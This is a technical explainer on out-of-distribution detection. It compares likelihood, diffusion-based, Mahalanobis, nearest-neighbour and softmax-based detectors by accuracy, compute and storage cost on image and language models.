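A detector can flag inputs that get low likelihood from a generative model trained on ID data, but this method can fail badly. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.09 for a diffusion model's likelihood with CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as OOD data, which means the house numbers got the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairings with CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues documented this kind of reversal in 2018.

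The usual explanation is that the point where a distribution's density is highest can be very different from a typical sample. For example, a bell-shaped distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32 by 32 colour image, is densest at its centre. But if the standard deviation is one in each dimension, a random draw lands about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units from the centre, and nearly every draw lies within two units of that distance, because the region around the centre has so little volume. The draws fill a thin shell, which is an example of what information theory calls a typical set, and a draw near the centre is extremely unlikely despite the higher density there. Images of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they may lie nearer the centre of the distribution the model has learned.

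A typicality test responds by flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. If $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over ID data, the test flags an input when

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| > \delta$$

In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, the typicality test has an AUROC of 0.87 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. But it can do worse than plain likelihood. With celebrity faces (CelebA) as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the test gets 0.63 and plain likelihood gets 0.81. These two scores come from different generative models, so the test may not account for the whole difference. Still, a single number captures little about an image, and an OOD image can have an average likelihood by coincidence. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the test gets 0.55.

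### From ten thousand passes to two

Most of the recent detectors that run a model more than once per input use diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images at many noise levels. Generating one image takes many passes through the network, and so does detection. Estimating the plain likelihood requires running the model at 1,000 noise levels. LMD hides parts of the image and uses the model to fill them in. DDPM-OOD adds noise, uses the model to reconstruct the image, and compares the result with the original. DiffPath follows a ten-step path between the image and noise and measures the path's shape.

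SCOPED, from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, avoids the path. A diffusion network's output already gives the slope of the log density, $g(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$, and SCOPED compares the squared length of this slope with the curvature:

$$T(x) = \frac{\|g(x)\|^2}{\kappa(x)}, \qquad \kappa(x) = -\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla_x g(x)\big)$$

This $T$ is unrelated to ODIN's temperature. The numerator and denominator have the same average over draws from the distribution. For the bell-shaped example, $T(x)$ is $\|x\|^2/3072$, which is close to 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre, so the ratio distinguishes the centre from typical samples even though the centre has the highest likelihood.

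Computing the curvature exactly would take one derivative calculation for each of the 3,072 values. SCOPED estimates it from a single random direction, using a Jacobian-vector product that takes about as much computation as another forward pass. It does this at two noise levels, so each image requires two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products. On real images the ratio does not settle at 1, so SCOPED fits a smooth curve to the ratios of ID images and flags any image whose ratio is rare under that curve.

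The table gives AUROCs from Barkley and colleagues. The average covers six pairings, three with CIFAR-10 as ID data and three with CelebA.

| Detector | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Plain likelihood | 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
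| DiffPath | 10 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| SCOPED | 2, plus 2 Jacobian products | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

If one pass took 10 milliseconds and the passes ran one after another, LMD would need 100 seconds per image and DiffPath 0.1 seconds. SCOPED would need about 0.04 seconds, or less if its two noise levels ran in parallel. DiffPath's steps can't run at the same time because each starts from the result of the previous one.

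More passes did not mean better detection here. LMD and SCOPED have the same average, although LMD makes thousands of times as many passes. Most of the rows are results from earlier papers that used different underlying models, so small gaps mean little. DiffPath and SCOPED use the same diffusion model, and DiffPath scores 0.05 higher. Some of that lead may come from tuning, since Barkley and colleagues say that DiffPath's settings came from a search over the OOD benchmarks, while SCOPED's came from ID data alone.

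None of the five detectors separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well enough to be useful. They also require keeping a generative model in memory alongside the deployed model. DiffPath and SCOPED reduce this burden by reusing one diffusion model for many tasks, but their accuracy then depends on which images that model was trained on.

### Two language models, or one model answering ten times

Language models produce likelihoods as a matter of course, and likelihood can mislead here too. A string of common words is likely under almost any model, whatever its subject. One remedy is to compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

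$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of text that resembles the fine-tuning data, so subtracting the tuned model's log-likelihood from the base model's gives familiar prompts low scores. Suppose a medical assistant receives a medical prompt with a log-likelihood of −390 under the base model and −350 under the tuned one. Its score is −40. A legal prompt with log-likelihoods of −300 and −310 scores 10. Ranking by the tuned model's log-likelihood alone would make the legal prompt look more familiar than the medical one.

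Computing a prompt's probability under both the fine-tuned model and its base model takes one pass through each, because a language model can process all the tokens of a prompt together. The fine-tuned model processes the prompt anyway, so the extra work is one pass through the base model, plus calculating the probabilities of all the prompt tokens, which serving software normally skips. Keeping the base model loaded as well doubles the memory needed for parameters. If the fine-tuning used a LoRA adapter, the operator can switch the adapter off to recover the base model, which avoids the extra memory but still requires the second pass. A company that rents a model may not have access to the probabilities from either model.

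The ratio also depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. An earlier likelihood ratio for images, which Ravikumar and colleagues described in 2020 as the state of the art, used a second model to correct for background statistics. It averages 0.37 on the six image pairings above, which is worse than guessing. This result is a reason for caution about ratios in general, but it does not measure how well base-to-tuned ratios work for text.

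Repeated sampling takes much more compute. The model answers the same prompt several times, choosing its tokens at random, and the detector measures how much the answers disagree. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which also runs one model repeatedly, this method keeps the network fixed between runs. Each generated token takes a forward pass, so ten answers of 200 tokens require 2,000 generated tokens, of which the user needed only 200. The server can process the prompt once and generate the answers in parallel, so latency grows less than total compute. The detector then has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and ten answers form 45 pairs to compare.

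Running a model several times per input takes even more compute with newer models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses a line of models that improve their reasoning by using more compute when they answer. If each answer is 5,000 tokens long, a detector that samples ten answers per input has to generate 50,000 tokens.

A small probe can avoid repeated sampling on each query by reading the model's activations on the prompt and predicting the disagreement score. The operator then needs to sample multiple answers only while building the probe's training set. With 5,000 prompts and ten answers of 200 tokens each, that takes 10 million tokens. A linear probe adds almost no computation to each query. But a probe trained on familiar prompts has to extrapolate to unfamiliar ones, which are the prompts it is meant to detect.

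Disagreement among a model's answers is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. When asked ten times to name a cat, a model gives ten different names even if it has seen thousands of such requests. It can also give the same wrong answer ten times to a question unlike anything in its training data.

### Asking a multimodal model

A large model that accepts both images and text could be given each image with a list of known classes and answer whether the image belongs to one of them. For ImageNet's thousand classes, at about three tokens per name, the list takes about 3,000 tokens. The server can process the list once and reuse the result, but it still has to run the large model on every image. If the model answers only yes or no, the operator also has no threshold to adjust, unless the service provides the probability of "yes".

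In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present MM-OOD, which uses the large model only before any queries arrive, to suggest names for things that might turn up. For near-OOD inputs, they pick the most representative picture of each known class and ask LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model, for classes that look similar but aren't the same. An example in their prompt pairs husky dogs with grey wolves, black stones and red pandas. For far-OOD inputs, pictures of known classes kept LLaVA's suggestions too similar to those classes, so they have an image generator draw a suggested outlier and show LLaVA that picture before asking again.

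At query time only CLIP runs, a much smaller model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. MM-OOD turns the matches with all the names into probabilities and computes

$$S(x) = \max_{\text{known}} p_i(x) - 0.25 \max_{\text{invented}} p_k(x)$$

A low value marks the image as OOD. The text side can be prepared in advance, so each query needs one pass of CLIP's image encoder. A run on the Food-101 dish images took about two hours on one A100 GPU. EOE, an earlier method that gets its invented names from text prompts alone, took nearly as long.

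MM-OOD's gains are small. On ImageNet-1K with four far-OOD sets, it improved on EOE's AUROC by 0.002 to 0.003, reaching 0.838 at best. On two small subsets of ImageNet that serve as near-OOD data for each other, average AUROC rose from 0.987 to 0.990, and the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images fell from 6.7% to 4.5%, a drop that could matter to an operator. But on four specialised collections of birds, cars, food and pets, CLIP's largest raw matching score, which uses no invented names, averaged 0.995, compared with 0.996 for MM-OOD.

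MM-OOD also has separate preparation procedures for near and far out-of-distribution inputs, and choosing between them depends on knowing which kind to expect. When that is unknown, Xu and colleagues suggest mixing the two sets of names in equal parts.

### Did the extra passes buy accuracy?

ODIN's extra passes seemed to improve detection on small images. Ravikumar and colleagues ran ODIN and maximum softmax probability on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers, with house numbers, Tiny ImageNet and pictures of scenes as OOD data. Averaged over the six pairings, AUROC was 0.88 for ODIN and 0.79 for maximum softmax probability. But ODIN changes the softmax temperature as well as the pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra passes contributed.

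ImageNet is a better test because Huang and colleagues also included the energy score, $\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$, which is computed directly from the logits. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) then tested scores that don't use gradients on the same network and the same OOD data, which came from image collections of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. In the table, the feature norm is the sum $\sum_i |h_i|$ from GradNorm's formula.

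| Score on ImageNet-1K | Passes the method calls for | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 forward | 0.79 |
| GradNorm, all parameters | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.81 |
| ODIN | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.83 |
| Energy | 1 forward | 0.83 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 1 forward | 0.86 |
| Feature norm × energy | 1 forward | 0.88 |

Both methods that need a full backward pass perform worse than scores that don't need one. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works well because it combines the representation with the output, and the table supports this. Their own score reached 0.92 with a different norm, but they found that norm by searching on the test data and acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

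In their tests on small images, which paired handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the second factor of GradNorm's formula did better alone (0.94) than multiplied by the feature norm (0.91). Anyone choosing between the two versions based on those results would have picked the one that does worse on ImageNet.

Barkley and colleagues compare the diffusion detectors with a one-pass detector on the same six pairings. This Mahalanobis detector uses no class labels and runs on the smallest of three pretrained DINOv3 image encoders. It averages 0.977, and reaches 0.86 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where SCOPED gets 0.48. The encoder was trained on different data from the diffusion models, so most of that gap probably reflects its better representation. ReSCOPED applies SCOPED's ratio to the same encoder's representations, which adds a pass through a small diffusion network and a Jacobian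 product. It averages 0.975, about the same as the Mahalanobis detector.

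## What does it cost to compare each input with stored training data?

The Mahalanobis detector in Barkley and colleagues' comparison ran its encoder only once per image. Unlike maximum softmax probability, however, it also needed ID data to measure distances from. Someone has to run that data through the model in advance and store a summary of it. For ImageNet, the summary takes up anywhere from a few megabytes to more than 10 GB.

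### Distance from a class

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the class-based version of the Mahalanobis score. Let $\phi(x)$ be the representation that enters the classifier's last layer. Suppose that the representations of class $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$. The log density of an input under class $c$ is then

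$$-\tfrac12\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c) + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on $\Sigma$, so it is the same for every class. The class under which the input is most likely is therefore the one with the smallest quadratic term, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, estimate the means and the covariance from $n$ training examples, $n_c$ of them in class $c$:

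$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i u_i^\top$$

Here $y_i$ is the class of example $i$, and $u_i$ is the difference between its representation and the mean of that class.

The detector score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance adds. Suppose that within each class both values have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a class centred at (0, 0), the squared distance of a point $(a, b)$ is $(a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)/0.19$. The point (2, 2) scores 4.2 and the point (1, −1) scores 20. The second point scores higher even though its Euclidean distance from the centre is smaller (1.4 against 2.8), because its values have opposite signs, which is rare in this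 class. About 12% of the class scores above 4.2, and only about one member in 22,000 scores above 20.

If the training data have no labels, one can fit a single mean and a single covariance to all of it. *Relative* Mahalanobis distance, from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), fits both versions and subtracts the label-free distance from the class-based one. To compare them, add a second class of equal size, centred at (10, 10):

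| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest class | Class-based score | Label-free score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The point (5, 5) lies in the empty region between the classes, but it is also the mean of all the data, so the label-free score treats it as fully familiar. The relative score detects (5, 5) but misses (1, −1), because the two classes differ only along the diagonal. Moving off the diagonal adds the same 20 to both distances, which cancels out.

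The 2021 paper proposed the subtraction because the plain score often fails on near-OOD inputs. The subtraction hardly helps on a mixture of OOD data. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. The class-based score accepted 42.5% of OOD images on average, and the relative score accepted 41.8%.

### Neighbours and residuals

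The normal distribution may be a poor description of the data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the representations of each class and found that they were not normally distributed. Their detector makes no such assumption. It scales every training representation to length one, stores them all, and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th closest:

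$$s(x) = \|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|, \qquad z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

Using the $k$-th neighbour instead of the closest makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training example. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet. The method needs no labels and uses only ID data to set the threshold.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the representation with the logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that the last layer discards information. A layer that turns 2,048 dimensions into 1,000 logits ignores at least 1,048 directions, and an input can be strange in those directions without any effect on the classification. ViM finds the directions in which the training representations are most spread out, called the principal space, and measures the length $r(x)$ of whatever part of a new representation lies outside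 it. It multiplies this residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the average scaled residual on training data equals the average top logit. The result serves as the logit of an invented "unknown" class, and the detector score is that class's softmax probability:

$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

For example, if the average top logit is 10 and the average residual is 2, then $\alpha = 5$. If two inputs both have logits of 12 and 8, but the first has a residual of 1.8 and the second has a residual of 3, their virtual logits are 9 and 15, and their scores are 0.05 and 0.95. Any detector that uses only the logits would give both inputs the same score.

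### What has to be stored

Before any queries arrive, all of these detectors need a forward pass for every training example they use. Sun and colleagues measured 7 milliseconds per image for a ResNet-50, and at that speed ImageNet's 1.28 million images take two and a half hours. That is a short time for someone deploying one model, but it adds up for researchers who want to compare hundreds. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) suspect that this computation time is why an earlier large benchmark left out detectors that use representations.

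Inverting the covariance matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ dimensions, or about 9 billion when $d$ is 2,048. A graphics card does this in well under a second. The inversion is more likely to fail than to be slow. If the variance in some direction is almost zero, dividing by it magnifies rounding errors. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had to leave one related method out of two comparisons because that method's rescaling step produced invalid numbers.

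The table gives storage for an ImageNet classifier with $d = 2{,}048$ and for a language model with $d = 4{,}096$ and a billion tokens of training text. The sizes are for 32-bit numbers, except in the language model's banks, which use 16-bit numbers.

| Stored object | Numbers | ImageNet | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | $C \times d$ | 8 MB | no classes |
| One covariance | $d^2$ | 17 MB | 67 MB |
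| A covariance for each class | $C \times d^2$ | 17 GB | no classes |
| 1% of the representations | $0.01\,n \times d$ | 105 MB | 82 GB |
| All representations | $n \times d$ | 10.5 GB | 8.2 TB |

The full ImageNet bank is about a hundred times the size of the ResNet-50 that produced it. For the language model, a billion tokens of text take up about 4 GB, and storing a vector for each token takes about 2,000 times as much space. Storing one averaged vector per document instead takes 8 GB for a million documents of a thousand tokens each, but a short strange passage may then have too little effect on the average to be detected.

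The memory needed for the class means grows with the width of the model, and the memory for the shared covariance grows with the square of the width. Neither grows with the size of the training set. Storing a separate covariance for each class would take more memory than the whole bank. Separate covariances wouldn't work on ImageNet anyway, because it has only about 1,280 images per class, which is too few to determine how 2,048 dimensions vary together.

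Using more than one layer multiplies most of these figures. The 2018 method stores means and a covariance for every layer it uses and adds up the layers' scores with learned weights. For a language model with 32 layers of equal width, the covariances take up 2.1 GB and the full bank 262 TB. The method also changes the input slightly for each layer separately, much as ODIN does, so every layer adds a backward pass and a partial rerun of the network. Finding the best weights for the layers requires examples of OOD data, as *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) points out. Müller and Hein report that researchers have since switched to using only the representation before the logits.

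### How long a query takes

In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2023) timed several detectors on one Tesla T4 graphics card with a small CIFAR-10 classifier (ResNet-18). Sun and colleagues did the same for ImageNet. The times are in milliseconds per image and include the classifier's forward pass.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
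| Maximum softmax probability | 0.53 | 7.04 |
| ViM | 0.70 | not timed |
| Nearest neighbours, all data | 1.95 | 10.31 |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the data | not timed | 7.04 |
| Mahalanobis, class-based | 2.83 | 35.83 |

On CIFAR-10, searching the whole bank nearly quadruples the time per image. On ImageNet it adds 46%, although the ImageNet bank holds a hundred times as many numbers, because the classifier is much slower there and the detector takes up a smaller share of the total time. The two columns come from different teams, so only the ratios within a column are meaningful. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger slowdown for nearest-neighbour search, which may be due to slower search software or to their batches of 200 images, which reduce the forward-pass time per image.

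The Mahalanobis detector is the slowest in both columns even though it stores far less than the nearest-neighbour detector. This may be because of how people program it. Evaluating the formula separately for each class takes about $C \times d^2$ multiplications, or 4.2 billion for ImageNet, about as many as the ResNet-50 itself needs. If the representation is first multiplied by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, a step known as whitening, the Mahalanobis distance becomes the Euclidean distance to the whitened class means. This gives the same scores with $d^2 + C \times d$ multiplications, or 6 million. Exact nearest-neighbour search can't be reduced in this way and needs $n \times d$ multiplications, or 2.6 billion.

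With a large language model, the label-free Mahalanobis score should add very little computation. At 4,096 dimensions, the score takes about 17 million multiplications. A 7-billion-parameter model performs about 7 billion for every token, so the score adds about 0.2% to the computation for one token.

### Shrinking the bank

A small random sample of the stored representations can work about as well as the full bank. Sun and colleagues kept 1% of the ImageNet representations, about 13 images per class, and reduced $k$ proportionally from 1,000 to 10. Their OOD data were photographs of plants and animals, two collections of scenes, and textures. The detector accepted 54.3% of OOD images on average, compared with 54.7% for the full bank, and the search added no measurable time. On a network trained to cluster each class more tightly, sampling raised the figure slightly, from 38.5% to 39.2%.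 So most of the 10.5 GB seems unnecessary, at least for a data set in which every class has about the same number of images. If some kinds of normal input are rare, a 1% sample could miss them, and the detector would then flag them as OOD.

The average also obscures differences between the OOD sets. With ordinary training, the full nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 11% of the textures, while the energy score, which needs no stored data, wrongly accepted 54%. The energy score did better on the three other OOD sets.

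Another option is approximate search, which checks only the parts of the bank likely to contain close neighbours. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which this takes milliseconds with billions of stored images. But their own timings come from an exact search, so they don't show how much detection worsens when the search misses some true neighbours. Approximate search saves memory only if it also compresses the vectors. At 64 bytes per vector, the language model's bank would shrink from 8.2 TB to 64 GB.

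Liu and Qin's own detector, fDBD, doesn't need the bank. It measures how far the representation would have to move before the classifier switched to each of the other classes, averages those distances, and divides by the representation's distance from the mean of the training data. Inputs close to the boundaries count as OOD. fDBD needs only the mean from the training data, and the rest comes from the classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10 it was as fast as maximum softmax probability, and it accepted 31% of OOD images compared with 34% for nearest neighbours. Averaged over Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet models, it accepted 48%, which was about a point better than nearest neighbours but worse than ViM at 42%. To stay this fast, fDBD needs a precomputed number for every pair of classes, which takes about 4 MB for ImageNet but 40 GB for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

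*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) also reduces the reference data to averages. Its detector stores the mean vector and the share of reference inputs whose length falls in each of up to 100 bands, and compares a new input with both. It could run on a Raspberry Pi and avoids inverting a covariance. But it ignores how the dimensions vary together, so it can't distinguish (1, −1) from (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example if the mean is at the origin.

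### Dividing by the length

The most useful correction to the Mahalanobis score takes almost no computation. Müller and Hein noticed that in many networks the length of $\phi(x)$ varies much more than a normal distribution with a shared covariance would allow, and that some classes have much shorter representations than others. In the network they examined most closely, short representations got low scores and long ones got high scores, whether or not the image was ID. A plain black image can therefore be mistaken for ID, because its weak activations produce a short representation.

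Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides each representation by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. Across the 44 ImageNet models, the average share of OOD images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one Swin transformer, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Only three models got worse, by two or three percentage points each, and in two of those the lengths were already well-behaved. They also note that most of the OOD sets contain some ID images by mistake. On NINCO, a hand-cleaned set from *In or Out?* (2023), the average improvement was larger, at 10.9 percentage points.

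Nearest-neighbour search depends on the same step. When Sun and colleagues left it out, the share of OOD images their detector accepted rose by 61 percentage points. Their detector therefore included it from the start, while users of the Mahalanobis score mostly went without it for years.

Before this correction, the Mahalanobis score was unreliable in a way that a deployer could hardly have predicted. In 2024, Müller and Hein tested 296 vision transformers trained in different ways. Most of those pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01 rejected almost all synthetic noise images. With a learning rate of 0.03, all accepted at least 30% of them, although classification accuracy could be just as good. The 2025 experiments suggest that normalisation largely removes this weakness. On one model pretrained with CLIP, the plain score failed 14 of 17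 noise tests and the normalised score failed none.

Later methods add to the normalised score. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the spread of an input's distances to the class means as well as the smallest distance, because an ID input tends to be much closer to one class mean than to all the others. A class-based detector already computes these distances, so the method needs no extra storage. Guo and colleagues instead adjust the covariance for every query, by subtracting the part of the new input that lies outside the principal space. On a ResNet-50, this lowered the share of OOD images accepted to 52%, from 60% with the normalised score. Each query then needs its own inverse covariance, though a standard formula can update the old inverse in about $d^2$ operations.

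### When the training data are missing

These methods assume that the deployer has the training data. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that the developers of most leading models either don't disclose their training data or make it hard to obtain. Their detector rescales the logits by a factor computed from the input's activations, so it needs access to the model but not to its training data.

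Labels may be missing even when the data are public. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on DINO, an image model trained without labels, with ImageNet as ID data and six OOD sets. The Mahalanobis score, using ImageNet's class labels, had an AUROC of 0.92. Nearest neighbours, which need no labels, reached 0.85. SSD, a label-free relative of the Mahalanobis score, reached only 0.52, close to chance, perhaps because a single cluster describes a thousand classes poorly. Barkley and colleagues' label-free detector did well with a different encoder, but on much less varied ID data.

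A deployer without the original training data can fit a detector to a sample of its own normal inputs. The detector then flags inputs that are unusual for the service, even if they resemble the model's training data. The sample required depends on the method. The overlap index needs only a few clean examples, and nearest neighbours needs at least $k$. ViM and fDBD can also use unlabelled data, but they require a classifier whose classes suit the deployer's task. A class-based Mahalanobis detector needs labels and several examples per class.

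The label-free Mahalanobis score needs more than $d$ examples for its covariance to have an inverse, and a sample only slightly larger than that can give misleading distances for new inputs. Suppose a deployer fits it to 5,000 prompts with $d = 4{,}096$ and normally distributed representations. Those prompts will have an average squared distance of about 4,100, but new prompts of exactly the same kind will average about 22,700, because the fitted covariance underestimates the spread in many directions. A threshold set on the original 5,000 would therefore flag practically every in-distribution input. The deployer can set the threshold on separate prompts, and can also reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to each variance before inverting the covariance. The nearest-neighbour detector avoids the inversion but also needs separate prompts for the threshold, because every stored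 prompt is its own closest neighbour.

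## Do detectors tuned on small image sets still work with a thousand or more classes?

Researchers used CIFAR-10 to develop many of the detectors covered so far. Its ten classes mostly look different from one another, but many of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes, such as its dog breeds, look alike. This similarity causes trouble for any detector based on the softmax, because the classes share a fixed total probability.

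### Similar classes split the probability

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. A normal photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for each of ten similar breeds and 0 for the other 990 classes. An OOD image gets a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest. Their top probabilities are

$$\frac{e^{10}}{10\,e^{10}+990}\approx 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+999}\approx 0.75$$

Maximum softmax probability therefore makes the dog look much more anomalous than the OOD image. The dog's low probability reflects doubt about the breed, not about whether the picture shows a dog. The largest logit ranks them correctly, at 10 for the dog and 8 for the OOD image.

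The ranking goes wrong because ten classes fit the dog equally well. The number of classes alone isn't enough to cause this error. If only one of the 1,000 classes were a dog, the photograph would get a top probability of 0.96, and the OOD image would still get 0.75.

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) described this problem and proposed MaxLogit, which flags an input when its largest logit is low. It takes no more computation than maximum softmax probability. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and another on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, and did not tune anything on the OOD data. The table gives some of their AUROCs.

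| ID data | OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of several sets | 0.901 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet-1K | textures | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-1K | scenes (Places365) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-1K | scenes (LSUN) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-1K | computer-generated blobs | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | computer-generated blobs | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Places365 | textures | 0.65 | 0.79 |
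| Places365 | other kinds of scene (Places69) | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The two scores performed practically equally on CIFAR-10, so a comparison there alone would give no reason to prefer MaxLogit. MaxLogit usually did better on the larger sets, but its biggest gain was on images of artificial blobs. Neither score worked well when the OOD images were unfamiliar kinds of scenes. Catching 95% of those scenes with MaxLogit meant also flagging 89% of the normal ones.

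Hendrycks and colleagues also tested their explanation with KL matching, a detector that allows for dilution. It stores the average pattern of probabilities for each predicted class and measures how far a new input's pattern is from the closest stored one. A photograph whose probability is spread over ten breeds can then count as normal, because that spread is typical of those breeds. KL matching had an average AUROC of 0.887 on ImageNet-1K, compared with 0.872 for MaxLogit, and the two tied on Places365. This is consistent with dilution causing many of the errors. For $C$ classes, KL matching stores $C^2$ numbers, which take up 4 MB for ImageNet-1K but 40 GB for 100,000 classes.

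When a photograph contains several objects, their classes also compete for probability under a softmax. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 0.90 with a classifier that can assign several labels to one image, trained on the everyday scenes of MS-COCO. Applying a softmax to the same outputs reduced this to roughly 0.7.

MaxLogit fixes only part of the problem. In later results from Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-1K, it raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90, but near-OOD AUROC stayed at about 0.76.

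### Sorting the classes into groups

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, measured how much worse maximum softmax probability detects OOD images as the number of classes grows. They trained classifiers on random selections of ImageNet classes, from 50 up to all 1,000, with 700 images per class. They tested every classifier on the same four OOD datasets, one of plants, two of scenes, and one of textures. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images accepted rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000.

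This experiment changes more than the number of classes. A random selection of 50 of the 1,000 classes includes only about one in twenty of the classes similar to any given class, so adding classes also gives each class more similar ones. Telling 1,000 classes apart is also harder, which may lower confidence on normal images for reasons other than similarity.

Their remedy, the minimum others score (MOS), works in four steps:

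1. **Group the classes.** For ImageNet, Huang and Li used eight broad groups, including animals, plants and manufactured objects.
2. **Add an "others" class to each group.** The classifier computes a separate softmax within each group, so animals no longer compete with furniture for probability.
3. **Retrain the last layer.** In its own group, each training image keeps its usual label. In the other seven groups, its label is "others". Every image therefore serves as an outlier for seven groups, and the method needs no OOD data.
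4. **Score new inputs.** The detector takes the smallest "others" probability over the $K$ groups:

$$s(x) = \min_{1\le k\le K}\; p^{\,k}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

An image of a dog gets a low score because "others" has little probability in the animal group, no matter how the rest is split among the breeds. A close-up of a texture should get a high "others" probability in all eight groups, and therefore a high score.

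MOS accepted 40% of the OOD images, compared with 54% for KL matching and 77% for maximum softmax probability. Processing 60,000 images took 3.2 minutes with MOS, 3.1 with maximum softmax probability, and 20.6 with KL matching. Increasing the number of classes from 50 to 1,000 raised the share of OOD plants accepted by 5 percentage points for MOS and by 42 for maximum softmax probability. On textures, however, KL matching made fewer errors than MOS.

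Grouping similar classes may not explain the whole gain. When Huang and Li assigned classes to groups at random, MOS still beat maximum softmax probability on three of the four OOD sets, though classification accuracy fell by a percentage point. Some of the benefit presumably comes from training the "others" outputs, regardless of which classes are grouped together.

Retraining took 20,000 steps of 512 images, about eight passes through ImageNet, which is much less work than training from scratch. Accuracy barely changed (75.16%, against 75.20% with an ordinary softmax). But MOS requires labelled training data and permission to replace the classifier's last layer, so someone who has only a finished model can't use it.

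MOS did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-1K. Its AUROC was 0.73 for near-OOD data and 0.83 for far-OOD data, both lower than for maximum softmax probability. Their retrained classifier was three percentage points less accurate than the original, so the training may have gone worse than Huang and Li's. The near-OOD result is unsurprising either way, because an unfamiliar animal still looks like an animal, so its "others" probability in the animal group may be low. Huang and Li tested MOS on images of plants, scenes and textures, which were unlikely to expose this weakness.

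### Whether CIFAR rankings carry over

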